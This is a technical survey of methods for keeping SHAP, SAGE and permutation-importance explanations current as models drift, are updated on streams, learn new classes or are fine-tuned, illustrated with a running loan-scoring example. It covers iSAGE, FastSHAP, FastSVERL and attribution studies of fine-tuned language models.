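In STAGGER, a perfect classifier for "small and red" reduces the average squared error by 8/81, or about 0.099, compared with always predicting the average. By symmetry, size and colour each get half of this reduction. For "medium or large", the reduction is 2/9, or about 0.222, and size gets all of it. PFI values have no such total, so it is harder to judge whether a given value is large.

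iSAGE draws one random order for each new observation, calculates each feature's credit with the current model, and smooths the credits with α as iPFI does. To fill in absent features, it offers both of the choices available for SHAP. The marginal version draws them from a store of recent observations. The conditional version trains an incremental decision tree for each feature to predict it from the others, and draws values from recent observations in the matching leaf.

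On an Agrawal stream, the marginal version gave commission some importance, while the conditional version gave it almost none. Muschalik and colleagues explain that salary already contains everything commission reveals, but this applies only to the orders in which salary is added first. When commission is added first, it carries information about salary, so an exact conditional calculation could still give it some credit.

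Muschalik and colleagues prove that when neither the model nor the data change, iSAGE approaches the true SAGE values and α limits its variance. They offer no proof for changing models, because such a proof would need strong assumptions about the data and the model. In tests with fixed models, iSAGE agreed with ordinary SAGE on average but varied more between runs.

To test iSAGE under drift, the researchers joined several streams with different rules and used a separate fixed model for each part, so they could calculate the correct SAGE values in advance. They compared iSAGE with a method that recalculates SAGE from the last 1,000 observations. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 runs.

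| Frequency of changes | iSAGE | Window, same number of evaluations | Window, 20 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| Middle | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| Low | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Extra computation barely helps the window method, because its main fault is that it applies the new model to old outcomes. In STAGGER, a perfect classifier for the new rule, "medium or large", is wrong about 21 of the 27 kinds of object under the old rule. Shuffling sizes lowers its expected error on the old data to 17/27, so size gets a PFI of −0.148 instead of +0.444. A running estimate avoids this fault because it calculates each term with the model and data of the time.

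In some runs, the window method reached the new values sooner than iSAGE, once the old observations had left the window. The test switched models instantly, but an incremental model takes time to learn a new rule, so the size of iSAGE's advantage could differ in practice.

In the electricity stream, one price feature has no values for about the first 20,000 observations. Running estimates from both iPFI and iSAGE revealed that the random forest started to use it afterwards, which a plot of the model's performance would not have shown. Muschalik and colleagues also simulated pressure sensors in a water network and trained a neural network to reconstruct their readings. When a sensor failed, its iSAGE value made it easy to identify.

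### Why this does not carry over to one applicant

In 2024, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, described iPFI and iSAGE as examples of a general pattern. A global explanation is an average over the data:

φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(x_j, y_j)

Each observation in the stream supplies one term of this average, so an algorithm can update a running estimate as each observation arrives and then discard the observation. The same approach works for partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction varies with the value of one feature.

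A SHAP value for one applicant is also an average, but it is taken over masks and background data, always combined with her own features. That average does not include the next applicant's score, so the lender has to query the new model about the first applicant specifically to keep her explanation current.

The lender could still keep a running estimate for each applicant on file. After each update, it would draw a random feature order and a background applicant for each estimate, add the original applicant's features one at a time, and smooth the results. With 20 features, this takes 21 model evaluations per applicant, or 210,000 for 10,000 applicants, after every new observation. iSAGE can update one global explanation with about as many evaluations as this method needs for one applicant.

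A worse problem is that the smoothed estimate can match neither version of a model after an update. Suppose version B replaces version A, and the estimate for an applicant with a steady income and high debt is halfway between the two. With (0,0) as background, her income has a SHAP value of 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B, so the estimate is 0.3. Adding the base value of 0.2 gives 0.5, but version A scores her 0.7 and version B 0.3. A delay of a few hundred observations may be acceptable when charting global trends, but not when explaining a loan refusal.

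A global explanation also cannot show which applicants are affected. The PFI differences of −0.25 for income and +0.25 for debt describe the change from version A to version B across all applicants, but the SHAP values of everyone without a steady income stay the same. To find the applicants whose explanations have changed, the lender needs a local method, such as monitoring neighbourhoods with CDLEEDS.

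### Attempts to keep local explanations current

Recalculating SHAP values is especially slow for the models that researchers often use on streams. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) examines adaptive random forests, which replace their trees as the data change, for use in communication networks. It concludes that standard SHAP is too slow for this use, and that a faster measure based on the splits inside the trees is also unsuitable because it performs poorly while the model is still learning.

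Some recent methods explain change but don't keep attributions up to date as a model changes. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) describes DeltaSHAP, published in 2025, as attributing changes in a prediction over time, for example while a hospital monitors a patient. If the patient's measurements change but the model does not, this is a different problem from explaining a changing model. The 2026 paper uses exact formulas to update Shapley values as a data window moves, but only for sums, averages and variances, which are far simpler than a trained model.

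*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) works at a level between local and global explanation, grouping the changes that would reverse the model's decisions and tracking how each group shifts over time. For a lender, this could show that applicants with steady incomes increasingly need to reduce their debts as well. The paper still describes a comprehensive explanation of drift as an open challenge. Kostrzewa and colleagues' method for repairing individual counterfactuals is also designed for gradual drift, where a few small adjustments are most likely to be enough.

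A more direct approach is to train a second model that predicts the attributions. In *On Handling Concept Drift, Calibration and Explainability in Non-Stationary Environments* (2024), Kebir and Tabia trained decision trees to imitate Tree SHAP on four datasets of network attacks and household activity. The decision trees explained 1,000 predictions in 0.002 seconds, while Tree SHAP took between 0.09 and 8 seconds. On average, between 94% and 99% of the five most important features matched Tree SHAP's. But on the two datasets for which Kebir and Tabia plotted the error over time, it rose at the points of drift. The decision trees had learned from old explanations, so they were least reliable at these points, when a user would most want to know what had changed.

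*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to an incremental local method. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and its policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes throughout training. The paper's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to produce Shapley values for the agent's predictions and keeps training them on the same experience that updates the agent. If the policy changes only a little, the networks should need only a small correction.

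The paper tests this on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation networks for each update to the agent. With one or two updates, the explanations' error spiked as the agent's play improved. The results suggest that updating the explanation networks more often can keep explanations accurate as the agent's policy changes, but one small game provides little evidence about a credit model.

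FastSVERL therefore moves the computation from each explanation into continuous training. A lender could do the same with FastSHAP by continuing to train the explanation network after each model update. The lender would still need to calculate SHAP values in the ordinary way for a sample of applicants, including some from every group whose scores had changed, to check that the network's explanations matched the updated model.

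## Neural networks trained in stages

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, so a developer can update it by training it further on new data. Continual learning is the study of networks that train on one dataset after another. Its main problem is forgetting, in which training on a new task makes the network much worse at earlier ones. Replay reduces forgetting by storing some old examples and mixing them into each new batch.

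### SHAP values as a network learns new classes

Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023), in *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, measured how SHAP values change when a network learns new classes in stages and never sees the old ones again. They used three benchmarks:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits. A feedforward network learned two digits at a time in five stages, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9.
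- CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, also with ten classes in five stages. The model was a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.
- Synthetic Speech Commands consists of audio sequences of 101 steps. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward.

They trained each network with two kinds of replay, ER and GSS, and with a "naive" method that has no protection against forgetting. They then explained 50 test examples from each of the first two classes, using 600 background examples and a version of SHAP designed for neural networks. A network that has forgotten may choose the wrong class, so they calculated SHAP values for every class and kept only the positive ones.

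For comparison, they trained another network on all the data at once, which gives it no chance to forget. Their first measure of drift, calculated for each class, is

M = (1/K) · (Σ S_i − Σ J_i)²

where K is the number of features, S_i is the positive SHAP value of feature i in the network trained in stages, and J_i is the value in the jointly trained network. M compares only totals. For the loan applicant (1,1), M between versions A and B would be zero, because 0.5 + 0.1 and 0.3 + 0.3 are both 0.6.

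For images, they added a measure that rescales the SHAP values, averages them over 4 × 4 pixel blocks, and compares the two networks block by block. The table gives this measure for the correct class, in units of 0.0001.

| Images | Naive | GSS replay | ER replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first class | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, second class | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, first class | 11 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
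| CIFAR-10, second class | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Replay roughly halved the drift on MNIST and reduced it by 53% to 85% on CIFAR-10. Without replay, the SHAP values for an image of a 0 or a 1 were strongest for the classes 8 and 9. The explanations were correct, because the network had started to favour those classes.

With replay, the LSTM's accuracy was between 80% and 90%, compared with 20% for naive training, but its SHAP values were further from those of the jointly trained network. Cossu and colleagues also tried an echo state network, whose recurrent parameters are random and fixed. It was about as accurate as the LSTM, and replay kept its explanations stable. A small convolutional network gave similar results, so the researchers attribute the LSTM's unstable explanations to the training of its recurrent part.

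The evidence for this is weaker than for images because it relies on M alone. M depends on the size of the attributions, so it can differ between two networks that rely on the same parts of a recording. Cossu and colleagues also do not report how much two jointly trained networks differ when they start from different random parameters. Some of the drift may come from that randomness.

### When explanations ought to change

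Explanations should stay stable only if the model should still use the same evidence. A network that only has to distinguish 0 from 1 can check for ink in the middle of the image. Once it also has to distinguish 1 from 8, it needs other evidence because both digits have ink there, so its explanations should change. The jointly trained network is a reasonable standard because it has to make all these distinctions.

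A jointly trained model would be a poor standard for the lender. Repayment among applicants with a steady income and high debt fell from 70% to 30% after interest rates rose, so a model trained on equal amounts of data from before and after the rise would score them 0.5, which is wrong for both periods. For the applicant (1,1), its SHAP values would be 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, halfway between those of versions A and B. Measured against it, version B would appear to have drifted, even though version B is correct for current applicants. Replaying old repayments would make the lender's model worse for the same reason.

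Whether an explanation counts as stable also depends on the method that produced it. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. They compared each network before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which they also let its earlier layers change. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the average overlap between the regions highlighted before and after, where 1 means identical.

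| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so the ranking is not completely reversed, although Elangovan and Ting describe it that way. They did not test SHAP or LIME, but the result in the loan example also depends on the method. The attribution of income for the applicant (1,1) falls by 0.2 from version A to version B with SHAP, but does not change with occlusion. Both results are correct, so anyone who claims that explanations stayed stable has to name the method.

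### A second network that produces the explanations

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train the network that produces FastSHAP's explanations, the explainer, without a training set of correct Shapley values. For a randomly chosen input x, class and mask S, training reduces the error

[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x; θ) ]²

where φ_i(x; θ) is the explainer's output for feature i and θ stands for its parameters. This is Kernel SHAP's regression, with masks drawn in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights. Kernel SHAP solves the regression separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all of them.

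On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took about seven and a half hours. But training FastSHAP took about eleven and a half hours, so it saved time overall only beyond about 1,500 explanations. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the threshold was about 130 explanations.

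If the model changes and the user trains the explainer from scratch each time, those numbers of explanations are needed for every version. An update makes the explainer outdated because it was trained to minimize an error that depends on the old model's v(S). By default, FastSHAP also trains a second network to estimate v(S) when features are missing, and the update makes that network outdated too.

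FastSHAP includes a correction that makes the attributions add up to the right total by dividing any gap equally among the features. Suppose the lender uses (0,0) as background, trains an explainer on version A, and keeps using that explainer after switching to version B.

| Applicant | Old explainer | After correction | Correct for version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |
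| (1,0) | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.1, 0 |

For (1,1), the total is already right, so the correction changes nothing. For (1,0), it brings the attributions closer to the correct ones overall, as Jethani and colleagues prove it must, but it assigns −0.2 to debt, which should get zero.

### Training the explainer alongside the model

FastSVERL continues training the explainer while a reinforcement learning agent learns, instead of starting again. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for explaining the agent's predictions of its future reward in this way.

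1. The agent acts, stores what happened, and updates its own network from the stored experience.
2. A second network learns to estimate the agent's prediction when some features of the situation are hidden. This supplies v(S).
3. A third network learns the Shapley values from those estimates by FastSHAP's regression.
4. The second and third networks receive a set number of updates for each update to the agent.

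Much of the stored experience comes from earlier policies, which may have led the agent into different situations. The method therefore weights each stored step by how likely the current policy is to take that action, divided by how likely the policy at the time was to take it. If the agent is now three times as likely to take the action, the step counts three times as much. The weights also need rescaling within each batch. In one test, using weights without rescaling gave worse results than using no weights.

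The paper tests joint training in two environments small enough to calculate exact Shapley values: a grid with seven positions and the small Mastermind game, which has two-letter codes, two possible letters, two guesses, 53 states and eight features. In Mastermind, the explainer's error starts low because the untrained agent's predictions hardly depend on the features and the untrained explainer's outputs are near zero. With 10 or 50 explanation updates per agent update, the error stays fairly low throughout training instead of spiking as the agent improves. More explanation updates also help on the grid, except for explanations of the agent's choice of action, where the errors are already small.

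The explainer can therefore keep up with the agent if it gets enough updates to follow the agent's largest changes and has stored experience that covers the situations the current policy leads to. Even with the weights, explanation networks trained on old experience were less accurate than those trained on fresh experience from the final policy.

The paper also trains explainers for much larger games, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged, but exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so nobody could check the explanations. The agents were also fixed, so whether an explainer can follow a changing agent at that scale remains untested.

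FastSVERL adds an update procedure that SHAP lacks. The procedure carries over the parameters of a network that approximates the Shapley values, while the definition of those values stays the same. FastSVERL explains only the current policy, so finding what changed requires saving the earlier explanations and subtracting them from the current ones.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

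Developers usually build language models in stages too, first training them on a large collection of text and then fine-tuning them on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare SHAP or LIME attributions for the same language model before and after fine-tuning. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) applies both methods to fine-tuned models, but it examines the effect of rewriting the training text to protect privacy. A before-and-after comparison may also be uninformative for classifiers, because the part that outputs the classes is often untrained before fine-tuning.

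The closest studies use other attribution methods. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to turn building regulations into computer code. They fine-tuned it in three ways: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters; LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters; and QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model. They deleted one word of a regulation at a time and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct code.

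Across 79 regulations, attributions for LoRA and QLoRA had an average cosine similarity of 0.451, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relationship. The average was only about 0.29 between full fine-tuning and the other two methods. The choice of fine-tuning method therefore seems to affect which words matter. Comparing two models fine-tuned the same way with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

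Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attributions while fine-tuning two small language models on two classification tasks for five epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch he measured drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the new attributions and the previous ones. He defined the stabilisation point as the first epoch where drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the run's median. It came at epoch 3 in every run.

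The definition alone can produce this result. Five epochs give four drift values, D2 to D5. If they fall steadily, their median is (D3 + D4)/2, which is also the average for epoch 3, while the average for epoch 2 is higher. Any such run will therefore "stabilise" at epoch 3, even if the drift is still large.

In his other, more informative experiment, he added to 80% of the training examples a marker that usually gave away the answer. The marker's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, so the explanations counted as stable at about the time the models relied most on this shortcut.

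In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) compared four models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them on harmful medical advice. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts describing emergencies. Fine-tuning lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A control model fine-tuned on correct advice showed no significant change.

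The researchers calculated each word's attribution before and after fine-tuning and took the difference. They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. For one prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution after fine-tuning, but the attribution for "mild" had risen the most. "Mild" still changed the most when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. The attributions seem to refer to the response each model generated. If so, the subtraction compares explanations of two different outputs, and part of the difference may come from the wording of the responses.

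Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that subtraction shows only a correlation with the change in behaviour. To test for a cause, they copied the original model's internal values at the third-to-last layer into the fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, while copying an early layer had no significant effect. The test gives stronger evidence about where the change lies, but unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, it requires access to the internal values of both models.

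A researcher could still use SHAP to compare the two models more cleanly by choosing one fixed answer, as Shi and colleagues did, and explaining its log-probability under both models with the same masks and the same replacements for hidden words. Subtracting one model's SHAP values from the other's would then give exactly the SHAP values of the change in that log-probability.
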